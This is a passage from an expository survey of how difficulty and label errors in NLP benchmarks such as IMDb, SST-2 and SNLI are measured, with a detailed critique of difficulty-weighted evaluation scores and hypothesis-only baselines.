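Mislabelled examples tend to be hard to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels in the WinoGrande training data, choosing examples that had been easy to learn, and retrained RoBERTa. Its confidence in the official labels of those examples dropped noticeably. They then built a detector that used confidence alone, and it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 training examples as mislabelled. When they checked a sample by hand, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

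The remaining 24% had correct labels but were difficult for the model. In another experiment, RoBERTa scored 77.9% on WinoGrande when it trained only on the hardest-to-learn third of the data and 73.3% when it trained on a random third. This suggests that many of the hard-to-learn examples have correct labels.

The method measures training examples, which is a drawback for judging a benchmark because the score comes from test examples. To measure SNLI's development examples, Swayamdipta and colleagues had to add them to the training data. They then compared the results with the labels that five people had given each example. Confidence was high where the people agreed and often low where they did not. Variability added little to confidence as a predictor of agreement.

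### Pointwise usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, ask how much a text helps a certain kind of model to predict its label. They fine-tune the model twice, once on the texts with their labels and once on the labels with every text left blank. The pointwise usable information (PVI) of a text x with label y is

PVI = log₂ g′(y given x) − log₂ g(y)

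where g′ is the probability from the model that sees the text, and g is the probability from the model that sees a blank. The unit is the bit, and a higher value means an easier example.

On a benchmark such as IMDb, where half the labels are positive, g should be about 0.5 for every review, so the formula becomes 1 + log₂ g′. A review scores 0.99 bits if the model gives the official label a probability of 0.99, zero if the probability is 0.5, and −3.3 bits if it is 0.05. PVI therefore ranks reviews in the same order as the model's probability for the official label, and a low PVI can have the same causes as a low probability. CoLA is a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Ethayarajh and colleagues judged some of its ten hardest examples to be mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset labels ungrammatical.

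PVI is more useful for finding out what makes examples easy, because a researcher can alter the input and measure again. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled the words of SNLI examples, BERT kept 92% to 95% of its average usable information, depending on the label. When given only the second sentence, it kept about half. So most SNLI examples are easy for BERT without word order, and many are partly solvable without the first sentence. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, 50 words alone supplied 0.490 of the 0.724 bits available to BERT.

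Different models give similar results if the dataset is easy enough. The correlation between the PVI values of different transformers was above 0.80 on SNLI but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, which contains less usable information. The groups that dataset cartography identifies also have distinct ranges of average PVI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar models can find the same examples easy by relying on the same shortcut.

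Other measures do not need labels. One is the similarity of a test review to the training reviews, which Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022) use on IMDb and SST-2 in *'Hardness' of Samples Need to be Quantified for a Reliable Evaluation System*.

### Human disagreement

Researchers can also ask several people to label each example, then measure separately how often they agree with one another and how often they agree with the official label. If people split evenly, the text is probably ambiguous. If nearly all of them choose the same label and it differs from the official one, the official label is probably wrong.

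These numbers don't show whether an example contains a shortcut, because people find plain praise and a rating typed into the review equally easy. Careless labeling can also make an example look ambiguous. In the Treebank study, agreement among the crowdworkers was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and some of the disagreement must have come from people who read too quickly. IMDb reviews have no independent ratings, and SST-2 sentences have only three each.

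### Four reviews compared

The table applies the measures to the four reviews from the start of this section. The numbers are invented but follow the formulas above. The difficulty b is calculated by assuming that a is 1 and that an average model succeeds as often as the weak models do.

| Review and official label | Weak models correct | Difficulty b | Confidence / variability | PVI, bits | People who choose the official label |
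|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A wonderful film with superb acting" (positive) | 98% | −3.9 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.99 | 99% |
| "Saw this with my brother on Tuesday. 9/10" (positive) | 95% | −2.9 | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.99 | 97% |
| "I can't say I didn't enjoy it" (positive) | 30% | 0.8 | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.26 | 80% |
| "Dreadful from start to finish" (positive, wrongly) | 2% | 3.9 | 0.05 / 0.03 | −4.06 | 3% |

None of the columns distinguishes a review that is easy because it says "superb" from one that is easy because it includes the rating "9/10". A researcher could tell them apart by measuring PVI again on the digits alone. The "9/10" review would stay easy, while the "superb" review would lose all its usable information. But this test only works for a cue that someone already suspects. It also can't show whether "superb" is a shortcut, because the word is a cue that also expresses the reviewer's opinion.

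The mislabelled review, "Dreadful from start to finish", looks like the hardest of the four on every measure that uses models. A sarcastic review that fooled the models completely would score about the same. Human readers can tell the two apart, because most would accept the sarcastic review's label if they understood the joke, and nearly all would reject the mislabelled review's label.

### Sentences that every classifier got wrong

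In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) examined why examples are hard. They trained BERT, ELMo, an LSTM and a bag-of-words SVM on six datasets of sentences, including the Treebank, and collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four models got wrong. They then sorted these sentences by cause, allowing several causes per sentence.

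| Feature of the sentence | Number of sentences |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | 277 |
| No sentiment expressed | 214 |
| Both positive and negative sentiment | 185 |
| Non-standard spelling or hashtags | 180 |
| Mention of something desirable, such as a hotel pool | 144 |
| Idiom | 132 |
| Negation | 97 |
| Need for knowledge of the world | 81 |
| Comparison | 68 |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 |

The most common problem was a wrong label, which affected a quarter of the sentences. In the part from the Treebank, 91 of the 452 sentences, or a fifth, had wrong labels. Negation and sarcasm, the usual examples of what simple models cannot handle, were much less common. Barnes and colleagues removed the mislabelled sentences and published the other 836 as a test set.

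A test example can contain a difficult feature, such as negation, and still be easy. A model can ignore negation that does not apply to the words carrying the sentiment. Barnes and colleagues found this kind of negation in 80% of the sentences containing negation that the classifiers got right, but in only 25% of those they got wrong. Counting the test sentences that contain "not" would therefore overstate how many test negation.

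The same training can also help with one kind of hard sentence and not another. When Barnes and colleagues trained BERT on the Treebank's labelled phrases as well as its full sentences, its accuracy on the negation sentences in their test set rose from 23.9% to 38.6%. Its accuracy on the ironic sentences fell slightly, from 20.8% to 18.8%, although there were few of them.

The collection is a less reliable guide to SST-2 than to the Treebank as a whole, because Barnes and colleagues used all five of the Treebank's labels. Of its 361 sentences in the published test set, 261 were labelled "neutral", "strong positive" or "strong negative". SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences and merges the strong labels with the milder ones, so a classifier that mistook strong praise for mild praise would have been right on SST-2. Clear label errors also seem to be rarer in SST-2, since the five people in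 Nangia and Bowman's study never all rejected an official label.

### Wrong labels on IMDb

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for label errors in ten datasets, including the IMDb test set. They first used a simple text classifier to find the 1,310 reviews, out of 25,000, for which it confidently predicted a different label. They then showed each of these reviews to five crowdworkers and counted the original label as an error if fewer than three chose that label.

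By that standard, 725 labels were wrong, or 2.9% of the test set. For 173 of these reviews, or 0.7% of the test set, a majority chose the opposite label. The other 552 had no majority, so their labels are better described as disputed than wrong. The true number may be higher, since nobody checked the reviews that the classifier did not flag. When experts checked unflagged images in ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, the additional problems they found raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%.

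An IMDb label is based on the reviewer's own score, so an "error" usually means only that other people could not tell from the text whether the reviewer liked the film. It is unfair to penalize a model for getting such a review wrong. A perfect reader that missed all 173 reversed labels and half of the disputed ones would score about 98.2%, only about a point above the record of 97.1%.

Northcutt and colleagues also tested whether correcting labels changes the ranking of models, though only on images. The ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same on the full test set, because few labels had changed. But it nearly reversed on the images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The larger networks had apparently learned to reproduce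 systematic labelling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected test set if the share of originally mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

This experiment doesn't show whether sentiment models behave the same way, but a test restricted to hard examples could easily contain that many wrong labels. If all 725 doubtful labels on IMDb fell among the hardest tenth of the test reviews, they would make up 29% of that group, and a model could score higher there by predicting the wrong labels.

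## Scores that weight examples by difficulty

Accuracy counts a correct label for "A wonderful film with superb acting" as much as one for "I can't say I didn't enjoy it". If a benchmark contains far more reviews of the first kind, a model can top the leaderboard while doing worse than another model on the second. Some researchers have therefore proposed scores that give hard examples more weight.

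Suppose a test contains 80 easy reviews and 20 hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy reviews correct, out of 80 | 78 | 70 |
| Hard reviews correct, out of 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 82% |
| Score when hard reviews count double | 75.0 | 78.3 |

When hard reviews count double, the maximum is 80 + 2 × 20 = 120 points. A earns 78 + 12 = 90 points, or 75.0%, and B earns 70 + 24 = 94, or 78.3%. The weighting alone puts B ahead of A, which has the higher accuracy.

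The reversal depends on how much weight the hard reviews get. A gets eight more easy reviews right than B, and B gets six more hard ones right than A, so B leads only if a hard review counts for more than 8/6, or about 1.33, easy ones. Choosing a weight amounts to guessing what share of reviews will be hard when the model is used. Counting the 20 hard reviews double has the same effect as testing on 40 of them, which would make a third of the test hard. At these success rates, B is the better choice if more than a quarter of the reviews will be hard, and A is better if fewer will be.

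### Three measures of difficulty

Mishra and Arunkumar ran the best-known test of whether such reversals happen with real models. They compared a bag-of-words model, three transformers (BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large) and six models built on word vectors. Each of the six used either word2vec or GloVe vectors, and either averaged them or fed them to an LSTM or a CNN. They report training all ten models on SST-2 and testing them on SST-2 and IMDb, with IMDb as the out-of-distribution test. The set-up follows *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which gives the accuracy of the same ten models, so it can be used to check Mishra and Arunkumar's results.

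Their first score, WSBias (weighted spurious bias), treats an example as easy if simple classifiers usually label it correctly. They measure this in two ways. Algorithm 1 follows the same steps as AFLite but scores test examples instead of deleting training examples. They fine-tune RoBERTa on 10% of the test set, then use its output to train a logistic regression and an SVM on many random samples of the rest. Each example's score B is the share of these classifiers' predictions for it that were correct.

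Algorithm 2 trains four classifiers on the benchmark's training set: logistic regression, naive Bayes and two versions of the SVM. For each test example, B is the share of the four that label it correctly, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

B measures how predictable an example is. Mishra and Arunkumar call it the amount of "spurious bias" in the example, but a review can also be predictable because its meaning is plain.

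The second score, WOOD (weighted out-of-distribution), treats an example as hard if it is unlike the training data. A program rates how similar a test text is to each training text. B is the average similarity over the most similar training texts, and Mishra and Arunkumar tried cutoffs from the top 1% to the whole training set.

The third score, WMProb (weighted maximum probability), gives more weight to answers in which the model is more confident, meaning that it assigns a higher probability to the label it predicts. A confident mistake therefore lowers the score more than a less confident one. The same review can have a different weight for each model, whereas the other two scores give it the same weight for all ten.

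### From difficulty to a score

All three scores use the same formula, summed over the test set:

score = 100 × ΣKW / ΣdW

W is the weight of an example. K is a reward d if the model labels the example correctly, and a penalty e, which is zero or negative, if it does not. The denominator is what a perfect model would get, so a perfect model scores 100.

The weights can vary continuously, with W = 1/B for WSBias and WOOD, so a review that the classifiers get right half the time counts twice as much as one they always get right. The alternative is to sort the examples by difficulty, divide them into two to seven groups, called splits, and give every example in a split the same weight. The splits can contain equal numbers of examples or cover equal ranges of B.

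With seven equal splits and weights from 1 to 7, the hardest seventh of the reviews gets 7/28, or 25%, of the total weight. Mishra and Arunkumar also tried other scales, including squared weights, which would raise that share to 49/140, or 35%.

Their main results use a reward of 1 and a penalty of −1. With these values and hard reviews counted double, model A would earn 90 points and lose 30, for a score of 50.0. Model B would earn 94 and lose 26, for a score of 56.7.

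### The reported results

On IMDb, with seven equal splits, all three scores were lower than accuracy. WSBias was 25% to 63% lower with Algorithm 1 and 11% to 40% lower with Algorithm 2. WOOD was 15% lower, and WMProb was 5% to 16% lower. Eight of the ten models changed rank under WSBias, nine under WOOD and six under WMProb. The drops in score and changes in rank were smaller on SST-2.

Under WSBias, the transformers' scores fell least and those of the models that average word vectors fell most. Mishra and Arunkumar conclude that simple models rely too much on spurious features. They also report that transformers did badly on the easiest reviews. When they divided the data into two to five splits, the GloVe LSTM made fewer mistakes than RoBERTa-large on the easiest split, although RoBERTa-large was more accurate overall.

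They also built an interactive tool that lets people choose their own splits and weights. Thirty-two practitioners from nine companies tried it and estimated on a questionnaire that it would cut their development and testing effort by 41% on average. This figure is not based on measured working time.

### The effect of the penalty

Much of the reported fall comes from the penalty and has nothing to do with difficulty. Suppose every review has the same weight. A model with accuracy a then earns a and loses 1 − a, so its score is

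a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

An accuracy of 75% becomes a score of 50, even though nobody has sorted the reviews by difficulty.

The same thing happens when the weights differ. Let A be the model's weighted accuracy, the share of the total weight that belongs to examples it labels correctly. Then

score = 100 × [A + (e/d)(1 − A)]

The table applies this formula to a weighted accuracy of 75%, with five of the combinations that Mishra and Arunkumar list.

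| Reward d | Penalty e | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 25 |
| 0 | −1 | Undefined |

The last combination makes the formula divide by zero. In the other four, a higher weighted accuracy always produces a higher score, so the penalty cannot change the order of any two models, though the weights can. Penalties may still be useful if wrong answers are harmful and a model can decline to answer, but here every model answered every question.

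The penalty alone could account for most of the fall for WSBias with Algorithm 2, which ranged from 11% to 40%. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, their bag-of-words model scored 73.9% and RoBERTa scored 92.8%. A penalty of −1 with equal weights would reduce these scores to 47.8 and 85.6, which are falls of 35% and 8%. The falls with Algorithm 1 were larger, and difficulty weights must have contributed to them if the models were about as accurate as Hendrycks and colleagues' versions.

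The penalty also explains why the simplest models lost the most. It subtracts 1 − a from each score, so it always lowers the least accurate model's score the most. The pattern would appear even if no model used spurious features, so it is not evidence that simple models depend on them.

The penalty alone would probably cut WMProb scores by 8% to 35%, but the reported fall is only 5% to 16%. If that estimate is right, the confidence weights must have raised the scores. That would happen if models were right more often when they were confident, as one would expect. But Mishra and Arunkumar report that every model's performance dropped sharply in the split where its confidence was highest. These results are hard to reconcile unless Mishra and Arunkumar's models were considerably more accurate on IMDb than those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

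### How rankings vary with the weights

The penalty cannot reorder the models, so any change in the ranking must come from the weights. The appendix to Mishra and Arunkumar's paper lists the models from worst to best under each scheme. The table below shows their ranks on IMDb, where 1 is best.

| Model | Accuracy | WSBias, Algorithm 1, equal splits | WSBias, Algorithm 2, equal splits | WSBias, continuous weights | WOOD, seven splits | WOOD, two splits |
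|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| BERT-large | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| BERT-base | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| CNN, word2vec | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| CNN, GloVe | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Bag of words | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Averaged word2vec | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
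| Averaged GloVe | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Algorithm 1 with equal splits moves RoBERTa-large from first place to fifth. With continuous weights, the ranking is the same as for accuracy, whichever algorithm supplies the difficulty scores. The same difficulty scores can therefore produce different rankings, depending on how the researchers turn them into weights.

A likely reason is that continuous weights change little among easy examples. If B falls from 1 to 0.8, the weight 1/B rises only from 1 to 1.25. With equal splits, however, a review in the second split counts twice as much as one in the first, even if the classifiers got one right 99% of the time and the other 100%.

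Algorithm 2 makes this problem worse, because five possible values of B cannot fill seven equal splits without breaking ties. Suppose each of the four classifiers is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All four will then be right on 41% of the reviews, which will all have B = 1 and nearly fill the three easiest splits. Some of these reviews would count three times as much as others only because of the order in which a program listed them. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so even more reviews would be tied.

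The continuous weight 1/B is undefined when all four classifiers get a review wrong, because B is then 0. Such reviews are the hardest, and the score is supposed to emphasise them. Mishra and Arunkumar must have dropped them or given them some other weight, but they do not say which.

On SST-2, BERT-base ranks first on accuracy and in every version of WSBias, so weighting by difficulty does not change the winner. The accuracy ranking is odd, because it puts BERT-base above BERT-large and BERT-large above RoBERTa-large. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite order on SST-2, with 95.6% for RoBERTa, 93.6% for BERT-large and 91.9% for BERT-base. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) used the same ten models and the same two datasets to study wrong labels. With clean labels, RoBERTa-large was again the most accurate model and BERT-base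 the least accurate of the three transformers.

The WSBias rankings with splits put all ten models in the same order on SST-2 and IMDb with Algorithm 1, and again with Algorithm 2, although the accuracy rankings differ between the datasets. Two such different test sets are unlikely to produce identical rankings by chance. Mishra and Arunkumar may have entered one dataset's results in both tables.

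If those results came from SST-2, the reversals on IMDb would be largely an error. Algorithm 2 swaps only the two weakest models relative to the accuracy ranking on SST-2, but changes the places of seven models relative to the ranking on IMDb. Algorithm 1 would move RoBERTa-large from third place to fifth, rather than from first to fifth. Checking this would require the models' individual predictions.

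### RoBERTa's mistakes on easy reviews

The claim that transformers fail on easy reviews conflicts with RoBERTa-large's fall in the ranking. Easy reviews have the lowest weights, so mistakes on them lower the score only slightly. If RoBERTa-large was the most accurate model and made most of its mistakes on easy reviews, giving hard reviews more weight should have extended its lead, but it dropped to fifth.

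The numbers also conflict. Mishra and Arunkumar describe RoBERTa-large's score on the easiest of the seven splits as only marginally positive. With a penalty of −1, a score of zero means that half the answers are wrong, so RoBERTa-large must have got almost half of this split wrong. Half of the split is 7.1% of the whole test set. Hendrycks and colleagues' RoBERTa got only 7.2% of all IMDb reviews wrong. If the two models were about equally accurate, nearly all of RoBERTa-large's mistakes were on the easiest seventh.

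With weights from 1 to 7, it would then lose only 0.5/28, or 1.8%, of the total weight and score about 96. That is higher than its accuracy, yet the reported WSBias scores are at least 25% lower than accuracy.

The results would make more sense if the splits were numbered backwards, with "split 1" the hardest. The same mistakes would then account for 3.5/28, or 12.5%, of the total weight, and RoBERTa-large's score would be 75, about 19% below its accuracy. This is much closer to a 25% fall, though still short of it. Reversed numbering would also explain why Mishra and Arunkumar found large differences between models in splits 1 to 3 and almost none in splits 6 and 7, since models usually differ little on examples that nearly all of them get right. This is a guess, but it fits the reported pattern better than the idea that three strong models fail on easy reviews.

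Algorithm 1's definition of "easy" also makes the claim surprising. Its classifiers use features from RoBERTa, so an easy review is one whose label a simple classifier can predict from those features. RoBERTa itself should do well on such reviews. The version in Algorithm 1 was trained on part of the test set, while the version in the ranking was trained on SST-2. This difference could cause some disagreement on IMDb, but probably not a failure on almost half of the easiest reviews.

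Mishra and Arunkumar suggest catastrophic forgetting as an explanation, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data. They attribute this to the large amounts of text used to train transformers. They did not test the idea, which they could have done by recording whether a model got the easy reviews right early in training and wrong later. It also seems unlikely, because the transformers were more accurate than the other models overall.

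The difficulty scores may be unreliable. In their study of wrong labels, Mishra and colleagues flipped some training labels at random, then scored the examples with much the same method as Algorithm 1. A wrong label makes an example look hard, so flipped examples should mostly get low scores. But when they flipped 10% of the labels, the flipped examples were spread almost evenly over most of the range, with 9 to 13 for every 100 others in each band of scores between 0.1 and 0.9. They conclude that wrong labels can fool this kind of filter. The result also suggests that the scores in that experiment had little to do with how well the text predicted the label.

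Even when this kind of score works well, it depends on the model used to measure difficulty. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) applied AFLite with features from different models. The stronger the model, the more examples the first round of filtering tended to remove as too easy. A ranking that uses RoBERTa to measure difficulty is therefore not neutral when RoBERTa is one of the models being ranked.

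### Three versions of WOOD

*Our Evaluation Metric Needs an Update to Encourage Generalization* (Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced WOOD, a score meant to measure how well models cope with unfamiliar text without needing a second dataset. It uses examples that differ from the training data as substitutes for out-of-distribution ones and gives them more weight.

The score has changed since then, and so has the description of the experiment.

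| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | SST-2 | SST-2 | IMDb |
| Out-of-distribution test | IMDb | IMDb | SST-2 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | None | −1 in the main results | −1 |
| Models that change places on IMDb | Not counted | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The 2020 formula is A₁ + 2A₂ + 3A₃, where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies on the most familiar, middling and least familiar examples. A model with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would get 460. Dividing by 6, the sum of the weights, makes the score comparable with accuracy and gives 76.7, which is 3.3 points below the plain average of 80. With the later penalty of −1, the same model would get 53.3. In this example, the penalty lowers the score about seven times as much as the difficulty weights do.

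The 2022 version, in Mishra and colleagues' paper on the hardness of samples, describes IMDb as the training data and SST-2 as the unfamiliar test data, the reverse of the other two papers. Nine of the ten models change rank on IMDb, as in 2021, and three do on SST-2. The experiments may have been separate, but the 2022 paper also refers at one point to the SST-2 training set, which suggests that its description was adapted from the earlier work.

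The accuracy ranking of the weakest models raises the same doubt about the 2021 paper. Hendrycks and colleagues' bag-of-words model was the least accurate of the ten on IMDb when trained on SST-2. When trained on IMDb, it beat both models that average word vectors, as it does in Mishra and Arunkumar's ranking. The gaps between these models are small, so this is weak evidence. But if the ranked models were trained on IMDb, the main results do not concern unfamiliar text.

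Mishra and Arunkumar claim that the word2vec CNN generalises best to unfamiliar text. They base this on its overall WOOD score, which was higher than any transformer's. However, BERT-base comes first with three to seven equal splits, and RoBERTa-large with two.

Direct tests on unfamiliar text contradict the claim, and they should take precedence over a score meant to predict performance on such text. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, the word2vec CNN scored 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for BERT-base and 92.8% for RoBERTa. With the datasets swapped, the scores were 83.0%, 87.6% and 91.0%. If IMDb was the unfamiliar test in Mishra and Arunkumar's experiment, their own accuracy ranking also contradicts the claim, with RoBERTa-large first and the CNN fourth.

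WOOD also depends on the assumption that unfamiliar examples are harder, which is only sometimes true. In the 2022 paper, Mishra and colleagues found that as similarity fell, the transformers made more mistakes on both datasets, but the word2vec models did so only on IMDb. They also showed cases where the pattern fails for BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. Similarity may partly reflect length and style, since a full IMDb review and a one-line SST-2 snippet can differ greatly while expressing the same opinion equally clearly.

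*Text-to-OverpassQL* (2023) found the opposite pattern in the task of turning questions about maps into database queries. The models did best on the questions least similar to those in the training data. Similarity between the correct queries and those in the training data predicted difficulty much better. Sentiment classification has no equivalent measure, because the correct answer is only "positive" or "negative".

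### Later work on difficulty weights

No direct replication of the ten-model experiment appears to have been published. Researchers mostly use difficulty to choose or weight training examples, and *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that few studies use it for evaluation. The closest follow-up is *ILDAE* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022), which shares an author with the original and covers 23 datasets, including SST-2.

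Varshney and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large repeatedly, varying the amount of training data and the share of wrong labels, and saved a copy after each pass through the data. This gave them 120 sets of predictions. They defined an example's difficulty as 1 minus the average probability that these copies assigned to the correct label. They then tested 27 other models, produced by training each of nine transformers, not including RoBERTa, on three amounts of data.

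Average accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose on every dataset, as it should if the measure of difficulty is useful. This counts against the claim that transformers in general fail on easy examples. The test included no bag-of-words models or LSTMs, so it provides no evidence about simple models.

The follow-up supports one part of the original argument. No model was the most accurate at every level of difficulty, so the best choice might depend on whether a user expects mostly hard or mostly easy examples. But when 27 models have similar scores, the most accurate one can also change between levels by chance.

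Varshney and colleagues also tested whether a weighted score predicts performance on unfamiliar data better than accuracy does. They weight each example in proportion to 1 + μd, where d is the example's difficulty and μ is a number they choose. If μ is 1, an example with a difficulty of 1 counts twice as much as one with a difficulty of 0. The score doesn't penalize wrong answers, so any difference from accuracy comes from the weights.

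They ranked the models on SNLI, then compared the ranking with the models' accuracy on other inference datasets. The weighted score agreed with those results 5.2% better on average, by a standard measure of agreement between rankings. The improvement was greatest on HANS, where models that rely on shared words do badly. This is better evidence for difficulty weights than a low score or a changed ranking, because it checks the new ranking against results on other datasets. But the gain is small, and they did not run this test on sentiment data.

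A score that gives the hardest examples the most weight partly rewards models for reproducing annotators' mistakes. Of 50 SNLI examples with very high difficulty scores, 72% had a wrong or ambiguous label. Correcting the faulty examples raised the average accuracy of the 27 models on them from 13.7% to 69.9%.

The hardest examples also separate models poorly, since nearly all models get them wrong. Varshney and colleagues therefore chose mostly examples of moderate difficulty to rank models with a small part of a test set. On average, this reproduced the full ranking better than random selection did. If the goal is to tell models apart, it may make more sense to give moderately difficult examples the most weight than to keep increasing the weight with difficulty.

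Some newer benchmarks weight examples by difficulty. *PolyMath* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning in many languages, has four levels with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It has no penalty, so a model that solves 75% of the problems at every level scores 75. The top level has 8/15, or 53%, of the total weight, so the ranking depends heavily on whether that level's problems really are the hardest.

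Difficulty labels that people assign in advance can differ from how difficult the examples are for models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve language models on questions about Indian financial regulations, which annotators had sorted into easy, medium and hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell the most, from 83.1% to 68.8%. For the other nine, the number of steps did not reliably predict which questions they would get wrong.

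## What it means to call a score inflated

Suppose one film review in twenty turns on a negation, and a model gets 20% of those reviews right and 90% of the others. Its accuracy is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 90% = 86.5%

The 86.5% score is an accurate estimate of how well the model would sort more reviews from the same website. On a test set of 25,000 reviews, the size of IMDb's, the sampling error is only about 0.4 points either way. But the score is far too high as a sign that the model understands negation, because the model gets four out of five of the reviews that depend on negation wrong. Learning to handle negation as well as everything else would raise its accuracy by only 3.5 points.

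Real models can behave like this, as naive Bayes with word pairs did when Socher and colleagues negated positive sentences. Its SST-2 score fairly estimated how well it would label more Rotten Tomatoes snippets, and was inflated only as a measure of something else. A critic who calls a score inflated therefore has to say what they are comparing it with.

### Guessing, baselines and stated abilities

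One can compare a score with guessing, with a simple baseline, or with a separate test of a stated ability. For the first two, a useful figure is the share of the baseline's errors that the model removes:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

where a is the model's accuracy and b is the baseline's. If a model scores 95% and the baseline 80%, the baseline gets 20% of the examples wrong and the model gets 5% wrong, so the model removes 0.15 / 0.20 = 75% of the errors. Against guessing on a two-way task, the same model removes 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%. (With b = 0.5 the formula becomes 2a − 1, the same number that a penalty of −1 for wrong answers produces.)

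On IMDb, RoBERTa-large scored 96.5%. It made 93% fewer errors than guessing, 74% fewer than naive Bayes with word pairs, and 60% fewer than the SVM with naive Bayes weights. The last figure understates the improvement a little, because some IMDb labels are wrong or disputed. If a perfect reader would score only about 98.2%, a model could gain at most 7.0 points over the SVM, and RoBERTa-large gained 5.3 of them, or 76%.

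The formula gives the net gain over the baseline, since a model can correct some of the baseline's mistakes and make new ones where the baseline was right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests models that diagnose why AI agents failed, therefore reports the losses as well as the gains. The formula does not change the models' ranking, because it subtracts the same b from every score and divides by the same 1 − b.

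A claim about a specific ability needs a test of that ability, such as Socher and colleagues' negated sentences or the edited IMDb reviews. Without such a test, a high baseline score is hard to interpret. Naive Bayes classifies most IMDb reviews correctly, but largely because reviewers use words like "superb", which is not a flaw in the data. A baseline is more informative when it lacks something the task is supposed to require, because it should then fail.

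### Inference without the first sentence

The classic example is natural language inference (NLI), where the correct label depends on how the first sentence, the premise, relates to the second, the hypothesis. A partial-input baseline given only the hypothesis should therefore do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on the SNLI test set.

In 2018, two teams found that hypothesis-only models did far better than that. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) used fastText, a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, which scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) trained an LSTM on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common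 label on six of the ten. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. On the other four datasets it did no better than guessing the most common label, so the weakness lay in particular datasets rather than the task itself.

SNLI's weakness came from how people wrote it. Crowdworkers saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many seem to have used the same tricks. They replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" to write the true sentence, added a purpose to write the uncertain one, and used "nobody" or "sleeping" to contradict the caption. The instructions may have encouraged this, because in their example two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors" in the true sentence, and the uncertain one added "to catch a stick".

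Test data written by language models contains similar clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a naive Bayes model trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 64% on SNLI and 82% on examples GPT-4 wrote.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had mislabelled. They tested three of the best NLI models of the time on both parts.

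| Model | Whole test set, % | Easy part, % | Hard part, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model (DAM) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The drop of 20 points or more is consistent with this, but the hard part probably also contains more ambiguous sentences and wrong labels, which could explain the drop too. The scores on the hard part also show that the models used the premise. fastText got every example there wrong, so a model that copied its answers would score zero.

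DIIN correctly labeled 72.7% of the examples fastText got wrong (the hard ones) but mislabeled 6.6% of those fastText got right (the easy ones). There are about twice as many easy examples as hard ones, so the net reduction in errors was smaller, at (86.5 − 67.0) / 33.0 = 59%. Compared with always guessing the most common label, DIIN removed 79% of errors. Its score of 86.5% therefore made DIIN look better at comparing two sentences than it was, though most of its advantage over fastText must have come from the premise.

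A low score can be inflated too. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a deliberately difficult dataset, collected in three rounds. In the second round, a RoBERTa model trained on this data scored 43.3% with both the premise and the hypothesis and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone, so adding the premise removed about 1% of the errors.

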